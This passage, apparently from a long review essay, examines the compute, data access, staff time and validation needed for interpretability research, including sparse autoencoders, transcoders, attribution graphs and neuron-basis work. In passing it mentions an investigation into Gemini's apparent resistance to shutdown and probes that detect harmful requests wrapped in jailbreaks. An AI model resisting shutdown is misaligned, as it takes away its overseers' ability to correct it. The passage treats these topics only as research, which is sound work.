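The disks then had to keep up with the processors. A single training run needed more than a gibibyte of data every second, and the team was often training several versions at the same site, so it built shared servers that let many runs use the same data as it came off the disk. Without a system like this, a team could buy more chips only to have them sit idle waiting for data. Anthropic's engineers had to do similar work after training, reorganising huge files of activations so that they could quickly find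 the texts on which a given feature was active. They built this infrastructure gradually, as experiments gave them more confidence that autoencoders worked.

### What large projects have cost

The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. Training them took about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took around $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least about $6 \times 10^{22}$. The formula gives a similar magnitude. Five versions at each of the 126 places come to $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which leaves out the release's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and several with a million features.

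These figures are from 2024, and the comparison with GPT-3, a model from 2020, makes the project sound bigger than it now is. At the prices assumed here, the computation would cost about half a million dollars. That is more than most university groups could spend on one experiment, but far less than a large AI company spends on training.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters. Besides autoencoders, it includes transcoders, similar networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers together, so researchers can follow a computation through the model.

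Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute and memory because the features in each layer need a separate set of decoder weights for their own layer and for every later one. A 26-layer model needs 351 such sets, compared with 26 for separate single-layer transcoders. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers if the software performs all of them. Software that skips inactive features reduced this growth to roughly linear, but the weights still had to fit in memory, so the team spread them over many chips. The team also saved training time by starting some multi-layer networks from trained single-layer ones. Even so, it trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, it trained only one kind of multi-layer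 network, crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of four chosen layers together and don't predict MLP outputs.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic thought it quite likely that their list of features was orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. For example, Google used roughly $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion tokens. Training one autoencoder of 131,072 features for each of its 42 layers takes less than 0.5% of that compute. But training autoencoders with fifteen times as many features on fifteen times as many tokens would take 225 times as much, about the same as training the model.

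The 2024 estimate applies to that year's methods, and some of the cost went to features that were never active. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder were never active, compared with 35% in their autoencoder with 4 million features. The larger one had more than eight times as many features but less than five times as many active ones. Better training would lower the cost. The estimate also matters only to a team that wants every feature, and whether autoencoders are worth the money is a separate question.

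Another approach puts the extra compute into the model itself. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers of 2025, which produced the small circuits that Gao described, have nearly all their weights set to zero. GPUs are poor at exploiting zeros scattered through a network, and the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. OpenAI trained GPT-1 with less than $10^{20}$ operations, so even at 1,000 times the compute, an interpretable equivalent would need less than $10^{23}$, comparable to Gemma Scope. An interpretable equivalent of GPT-3 would need $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which would cost at least $260 million in rent. These estimates assume that the compute multiple stays the same as models grow, which could well be wrong.

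Small projects are still cheap in 2026. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) includes autoencoders trained on about 50 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The formula gives $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations for one with 16,384 features, which would take four minutes on the GPU. Running the model takes at most another 45 minutes, and the total rent is under $3. Lieberum and colleagues used 80 times as many tokens for autoencoders with the same number of features. The October paper also evaluates Gemma Scope's autoencoders alongside its own, which shows how a large public release can support cheap experiments two years later.

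### Access to models

These calculations only help a team that can access the model's activations. Companies sell access to their best models through services that return text, which is enough for testing prompts but not for patching, steering or training an autoencoder. Sometimes a team can study an open model with similar behaviour instead, but the findings may not carry over to the closed model.

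Open weights give access only to teams with enough GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. With 80 gigabytes on each GPU, a team needs at least 25 GPUs to hold the model, and in practice probably four machines with eight each. At $3 per GPU per hour, those 32 GPUs cost $96 an hour, even if the experiment needs only a few minutes of arithmetic. Many large models use only a small part of their weights on any one token, so they need relatively little computation for their size, but all the weights have to be available. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory needed but slightly changes the activations researchers want to study.

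The National Deep Inference Fabric spreads this fixed cost over many users, who send it instructions for which activations to read, which to change and what to return. Someone with a laptop can then patch a model too large to fit on it. The service suits short experiments on the models it hosts, but it is less useful for training a large autoencoder, which needs billions of activations.

Researchers can use released autoencoders and transcoders instead of training their own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), also from October, uses existing transcoders for Gemma 3, Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen 3 models, as well as some that its authors trained and released. The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters. People who only want to look at features can use Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an interactive introduction to the features of Gemma 2 2B that runs in a browser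 on the website Neuronpedia. But a released autoencoder is tied to a particular model, set of layers and training text, so a team studying something else has to train its own.

Some questions also require the training data. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit that develops open models, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's complete set of materials for the later stages of training. One of these stages uses examples of better and worse answers to teach a model which kind to give. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples and tested fixes that kept the improvements in ability. With only the finished weights, its researchers could have found where the behaviour arose inside the model, but they could not have traced it to specific training examples.

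Goodfire has also gained access to closed models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use OpenAI's own platform to analyse the internals of its models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations may receive model checkpoints saved during training, source code and training data, and may be able to talk to OpenAI's staff.

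It is unclear how much this will help research elsewhere. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra interpretability work but thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Other researchers will probably not be able to repeat an analysis of an unreleased model, so they will have to take much of it on trust.

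Critics also objected to the limits on access. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers talking to employees important because they can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them over time. These conversations can save interpretability researchers a lot of work, because an employee may know that a strange behaviour began when somebody changed the training data, which outsiders might take weeks to infer from activations.

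### If the compute budget were ten times larger

A team can test whether compute limits its project by writing down what it would do with ten times as much and asking whether that could change its conclusions. If it couldn't, a 10% increase won't help either, and compute is not the bottleneck. If it could, the team still has to consider what the same money would achieve if spent on staff.

Some projects would clearly change with more compute. Google DeepMind might have trained cross-layer transcoders for models above a billion parameters. A team that relies on gradient estimates to shortlist connections could test far more of them directly and find out how often it overlooks something. Teams could also repeat their training runs. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders from different random starting points, but only at selected layers and for one combination of size and sparsity. More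 repeats would show more reliably which features recur and which appear only by chance in a particular run. Teams could also train more capable weight-sparse models at the same penalty.

Adding compute would lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error less than a team might expect. Templeton and colleagues found that their autoencoders' training loss falls approximately as a power of compute. With an illustrative exponent of −0.08, ten times the compute reduces the loss by only 17%.

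More compute would hardly change many projects. Researchers looking for a circuit in GPT-2 small can already run more patching experiments than they can interpret. A team that wants to trace a behaviour to its training examples needs access to the training data, which more GPUs won't provide.

More compute can even create more work for people. Ten times the compute would be enough to train an autoencoder with 1.3 million features instead of 131,072 on the same number of tokens. If a researcher spent one minute on each feature, the smaller set would take about 2,200 hours to review, or more than a working year, and the larger set would take more than ten working years.

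## Finding where researchers' time goes

Researchers on an interpretability project spend time choosing a question, building a dataset that isolates the behaviour, reading activations, ruling out rival explanations and writing up. They rarely publish how long each stage took. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review from August 2025, Nanda and Lindsey suggest measuring how long it takes to get from a newly observed behaviour to a correct explanation, and they list how to do this as an open question. Most existing figures are researchers' own estimates of the time they spent reading activations.

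### Analysing a circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues' 2022 analysis of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John shows what people had to do when they had few automatic tools. They made the later stages easier by choosing a convenient task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses the task, points out that success is easy to score because the right answer is a single token, and that the templates vary in controlled ways. A question such as why a model flattered a user has neither advantage.

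Building the dataset took more thought than filling in templates. The researchers needed their mean ablations to remove the information that one name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged each template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. The code would also have run with the more obvious averages, so someone had to notice that those were wrong.

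Reading the activations also involved deciding what not to test. After finding the heads that copy Mary's name, the researchers wanted to know what directs those heads to Mary. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match. Other heads could influence any of the three. The researchers didn't test the values because these heads seemed simply to copy names. They didn't test the keys because Mary's name comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little information about the task. They tested the queries and found four heads that use them to direct the copying heads to Mary.

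The researchers also had to decide when to stop. Two heads pushed the model away from the correct name, and the researchers speculate that this may keep it from being overconfident. Disabling any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The researchers left this result for later work.

### The first automatic tools

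ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search for important connections, but a researcher still has to supply the task, the contrasting prompts, the output score and the threshold for removing a connection. ACDC then returns a list of connections with no explanation of what they do. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that after researchers find and verify a circuit, they still have to work out what each part does, whether the steps form a recognisable algorithm, and whether the explanation covers other outputs.

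OpenAI's neuron descriptions, also from 2023, automated some of the labelling. As Arora and colleagues explain, one language model proposes a description of a neuron, and another uses that description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

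The bars show averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "drove", "through", "Texas" and "Oklahoma" are 0, 0, 6 and 2. From the description "mentions of Texas", the second model predicts 0, 0, 8 and 0. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.94, although the description misses the neuron's response to Oklahoma. Testing on more text would lower the correlation if the text mentioned enough other states, but a person reading these four words and their activations might already suspect that the neuron responds to states in general.

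Even a perfect description of each neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Researchers had one tool for finding connections between parts and another for describing the parts, but neither did both.

### Building and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph combines the two. It is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP layers, so that the diagram can show features instead of neurons. On its own, the replacement is only roughly accurate. For an 18-layer research model, the best one predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts.

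To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches the original exactly. The added corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. An arrow from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the strength

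$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. If a Texas feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a reader can see where its activity came from.

The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software removes the nodes that contribute least to the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and in the original method a person then takes over.

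*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The researchers labelled each feature by looking at texts on which it was active, then grouped related features into "supernodes" such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The simplified graph had a direct path from Dallas to Austin and another through Texas. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

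This kind of graph cannot replace all of Wang and colleagues' work. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Half of the heads in the Mary and John circuit help control where other heads attend, and the graph leaves this out. Researchers have since proposed an extension that covers attention.

### Hours per explanation

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that a circuit takes a few hours of work, even when the prompt has only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues consider this drastically faster than starting a research project from scratch. But the estimates assume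 that the transcoder already exists and that the researcher has learned to use a fairly complex interface.

They also apply only when the method works. The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. Even in the successful cases, the graphs revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

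If each prompt took three hours and one in four yielded a satisfying account, each account would take 12 hours on average. A thousand accounts would take 12,000 hours, or between six and seven person-years.

The total depends heavily on how quickly researchers recognise a failure. If a success takes $t_s$ hours, a failure takes $t_f$ hours and a share $p$ of prompts succeed, the average cost of an account is

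$$t_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,t_f$$

| Illustrative case | Hours per account | Hours for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours a prompt, one success in four | 12 | 12,000 |
| The same, but researchers drop failures after half an hour | 4.5 | 4,500 |
| Tools halve the time for every prompt | 6 | 6,000 |
| Better methods raise successes to one in two | 6 | 6,000 |

Doubling the success rate saves as much time as halving the work on every prompt. Learning to spot a hopeless graph after half an hour saves more time than either, and it needs no new technology if experienced researchers can already do it.

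The average is useful only to a team that can swap one prompt for another. Someone investigating why a model attacked a particular computer can't switch to an easier case. If the graph for that case is mostly error nodes, the bottleneck is the method, because spending more hours reading the graph won't help.

A general explanation also needs more than one graph. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare a graph to a record of a program's execution, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how the model adds any two numbers. If finding the general rule required a satisfying account of each of 20 different sums, the work would take 240 hours at the rate above.

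### What later tools have changed

Anthropic made circuit tracing much more accessible before anyone had automated reading the graphs it produces. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models and a website where people could explore the graphs. By August 2025, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site. Annotating them all at one to two hours each would have taken 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

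Labelling and grouping features was hard to automate because the right group depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, but for this prompt it mattered only that the word begins with D. In a prompt about electronics, its meaning might have mattered instead. The researchers tried several automatic clustering methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed. They sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

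Later tools have come much closer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by fixed rules, so a researcher can trace every assignment to a particular threshold and correct it. Arora and colleagues' system groups neurons by which prompt words activate them and which outputs they promote, then uses language models to write and score descriptions. The team compared these descriptions with human labels for eight groups in the circuit for questions like the one about Dallas. For the words that activate a group, the average correlation was 0.78 for human labels and 0.77 for automatic ones. For the outputs a group promotes, the automatic labels did better, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.65 for human labels.

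A language model also did the scoring, so the comparison may favour labels that suit a language model over ones that help a person. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups. But the result is evidence against the assumption that people have to write the labels because machines do it badly.

Their system also works directly on neurons, so a team can use it without training a transcoder. Working with neurons looks practical for some behaviours. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

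Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method, giving GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and asking it to form the groups. Grouping cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585. They tested the groups on 15 graphs that people had annotated, by giving a language model a group's description and ten pieces of text and asking which five activated the group. The model scored 82% with the human groups and between 82% and 84% with the automatic ones. Guessing would score 50%.

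They then wrote 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state before naming its capital. The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Of the other three, it missed features that were there in two, and the pruned graph contained none in the third. Amplifying the groups it had found made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

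This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers knew in advance what the intermediate step should be. They also tried a search without a known answer. The system annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, another language model rated how interesting they were, and the researchers read the top ten and found two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the model continued the text, it wrote about the Fork of the Flathead River, so it may have been planning ahead.

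At the earlier rate, annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The system reduced this to writing the instructions and reading ten graphs. But the researchers did not review the 990 graphs that the language model rejected, so they relied on it to identify the interesting ones. They could estimate how many it missed by reading a random sample of the rejected graphs, though this would take more time.

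Researchers can also save time by asking a narrower question. *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) makes a factual edit and looks for the features whose role in the graph changes. This leaves researchers with fewer features to consider, but they first have to think of an informative edit. Labelling, which took up most of the time in the 2025 estimates, is now quick, at least for simple prompts on small models. Most of the remaining work is deciding what to compare and whether to believe the answer, and research agents now attempt some of that too.

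### Ruling out rival explanations

Faster labeling does little to settle which of two explanations is right. When researchers trace addition with attribution graphs, they find features that act like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of numbers. Other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen suspect that the transcoders partly cause the difference, because training encourages them to preserve information but not its geometric arrangement. Better labels for the lookup features wouldn't reveal this. Patel and colleagues' automatic labels were also too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic.

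Nanda gave another example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the old fact. But the edit could instead have added a new association strong enough to outweigh the old one. Later work supported this second explanation. The edited model also answered "Rome" when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

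The Obama question takes seconds to run, but it was difficult to think of a question on which the two explanations would predict different answers. Lindsey and colleagues similarly point out that when researchers test hypotheses one at a time, the total effort is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the effort of testing each. Software has reduced the effort per test, but the number of guesses still depends on how well a person or system guesses.

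Researchers' guesses about how a model works are sometimes wrong. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The researchers expected the model to improvise until the last word, but the attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed how the line ended. A researcher who tested only theories of improvisation could have spent a long time refining a wrong theory.

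### Experience and mentoring

Experience affects how quickly researchers read a graph and which graph they choose to read. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of ten minutes is for a trained reader, and they publish no equivalent for beginners. Choosing a good problem can save far more time, but even senior researchers misjudge problems. Nanda told Wiblin that he investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown because he thought the danger might be real. His manager had expected it to be boring, and Nanda concluded that the manager was right. He lost little time because simple methods were enough to answer the question.

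Nanda concluded that people outside large companies can do this kind of research with good open models. They need to vary a prompt carefully and seriously consider that their first interpretation may be wrong. Neither requires much compute, but beginners may need someone to point out the explanation they have overlooked.

When experienced researchers spend time on a training programme, the research it produces can also help people outside the programme. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme led the project that produced the free circuit-tracing library, in collaboration with the research group Decode. Patel and colleagues at Stanford later used the library to generate the graphs for their main experiments.

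Mentoring also takes those researchers away from their own work. A mentor who met six trainees for an hour a week each over 12 weeks would spend 72 hours, enough for six satisfying accounts at the earlier rate of 12 hours each. A trainee working 40 hours a week would spend 480 hours on a project in that time. If the mentor steered one trainee away from a question that would have led nowhere, the trainee would save more than six times as many hours as the mentor spent on all six. The benefit would be smaller if the trainee would have noticed the problem after two weeks anyway, or if the mentor's preferred question turned out no better.

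## Testing whether the methods work

More compute or a better mentor helps a project only if its method can answer the question. When a team fails to explain a behaviour, it has to work out whether it ran short of resources or chose a method that doesn't work.

One way to test a method is to give it and a baseline (the simplest existing method for the task) the same compute and staff time, then see what a larger budget changes. Suppose a team wants to detect prompts that ask for help with a crime. With 100 GPU-hours and a week of work, a linear probe catches 95% of them and a more elaborate method catches 85%. If the elaborate method catches 98% with ten times the budget, the team was short of resources. If it catches only 86%, the team should use the probe or look for another method.

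It is hard to give a method and its baseline equal staff time, because researchers may spend months on a method they believe in and an afternoon on the baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for settings where autoencoders should have an advantage. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly misled them. They had wanted autoencoders to perform better, but each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline, the improvement disappeared.

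A method can also beat the baseline for the wrong reason. Researchers therefore test it on unfamiliar data, because a classifier may have learned some accident of its training examples. They run it on a network with random weights, where an equally good result can't come from anything the network learned. They also repeat the work with another random seed, which changes the starting point of the training, to see whether they get the same explanation.

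In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers tested so many places that some matched by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. If a team checked 131,072 features for a link to deception, using a test that an unrelated feature passes 1% of the time, about 1,300 would pass even if none had anything to do with deception. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

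### Autoencoders against simple baselines

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests. They expected the autoencoders to help on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe has a weight for every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental cues, whereas a probe limited to a few autoencoder features should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

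The researchers took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They made others harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the request. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes hadn't seen.

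On Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On unfamiliar examples it did significantly worse than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent. They couldn't determine the reason for the gap. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe on the original activations was combining many concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder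 failed to learn. Either way, a team that needed a detector would have gained more from using that probe than from spending longer on the autoencoder.

Autoencoders also did badly at steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per task. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($r$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

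$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence might score 2 for the concept but only 1 each for relevance and fluency, giving an overall score of 1.2. If it were gibberish and scored 0 for fluency, the overall score would be 0. Without this penalty, a method could score best by steering so hard that the model repeated one word.

Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to get the model to express it, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further. Autoencoders did worse than a simpler method, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This simpler method was also among the best at detecting concepts, and it outperformed autoencoders there too.

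The simple methods were also cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each example that a language model wrote, so the 72 positive examples for a concept cost less than half a cent. If an autoencoder with 131,072 features cost $1,600 to train, each feature would cost just over a cent. That is reasonable for a team that wants to look at all the features, but $1,600 is a very high price for a team that wants to steer towards a single concept.

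In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the steering result. The benchmark took its concepts from existing descriptions of autoencoder features, so a feature with a poor description could fail even if it steered well towards something else. When they used labelled examples to choose and describe the features, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to poor descriptions, which researchers can improve. But their procedure needs labelled examples, and autoencoders were attractive mainly because they didn't need them. Prompting had also outperformed finetuning in the original test.

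### Random networks and repeated training

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of when the feature was active, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

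In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially with larger models. The test could detect failure, since the score fell nearly to the level of guessing when a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token.

A random network can score well because it turns every "dog" into the same list of numbers at the start, and its layers preserve much of the difference between that list and the one for "cat". An autoencoder can then find a feature for "dog" even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few. The usual score doesn't measure this effect of training.

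The usual average also counts every feature equally. Smith and colleagues argue that a hard-to-interpret feature that is active very often should count for more than one that is rarely active, and they tried weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

Autoencoders also learn different features from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained an autoencoder twice on one layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but a different random seed. Only 30% of about 131,000 features appeared in both runs. They saw the same problem in three models and several kinds of autoencoder. It was worse in the newer kind that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, though researchers had preferred this kind for its better reconstruction.

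Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement is less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. The features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The others mostly respond to rare details of how a text is written. Even these aren't pure noise, because they fall within regions that do recur. Similarly, one run might describe positions on a map by distance north and east, and another by distance northeast and northwest. The two descriptions would share no direction but cover the same map.

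They also built more stable autoencoders by pooling features from several runs, without losing any explained variance. A team with spare compute can therefore make its features somewhat more reliable, but it can't recover lost information about harmful intent in the same way. A researcher whose explanation depends on a single feature should at least check that the feature appears in a second run.

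### Where autoencoders have helped

While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues used autoencoders to look for accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. They found several, including prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them. This made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the ordinary probe might otherwise have relied on those differences. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws about as well with simple methods.

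Autoencoders have a better record when nobody knows what to look for. Besides the rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google DeepMind gives the example of features that distinguish people and things a model has learned facts about from ones it hasn't. A probe could have detected this difference too, but somebody would have had to think of it first and collect examples of both kinds.

Discovery with an autoencoder is harder to compare with a baseline. A fair test would give a second team the same model and the same number of hours, but no autoencoder, and count how many of the first team's findings it also made. An autoencoder could still be worth having if it led researchers to one good hypothesis a month, even if they then used a probe for all the testing.

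### Whether networks need untangling

Researchers adopted autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, argued that the field had misread its evidence. For example, a car feature in the image network InceptionV1 had seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there. Another neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that cats and cars share a V shape, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*.

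Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the main problem, neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to unrelated things instead.

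For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Neurons often pick up related jobs as they develop. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

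The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function and how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata considers the figure a rough guide and says it mattered mainly because early readers wanted a number.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with more systematic tests at Goodfire. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, or "experts". When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

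They then had research agents describe individual neurons and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a rough description of a neuron for Colorado would separate its passages from random ones. Telling them from passages about Utah would be harder. In another test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. Gao proposed a similar test for features in 2025, though here the researchers applied it only where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions were also good enough to use for writing texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

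In the same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The topics seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

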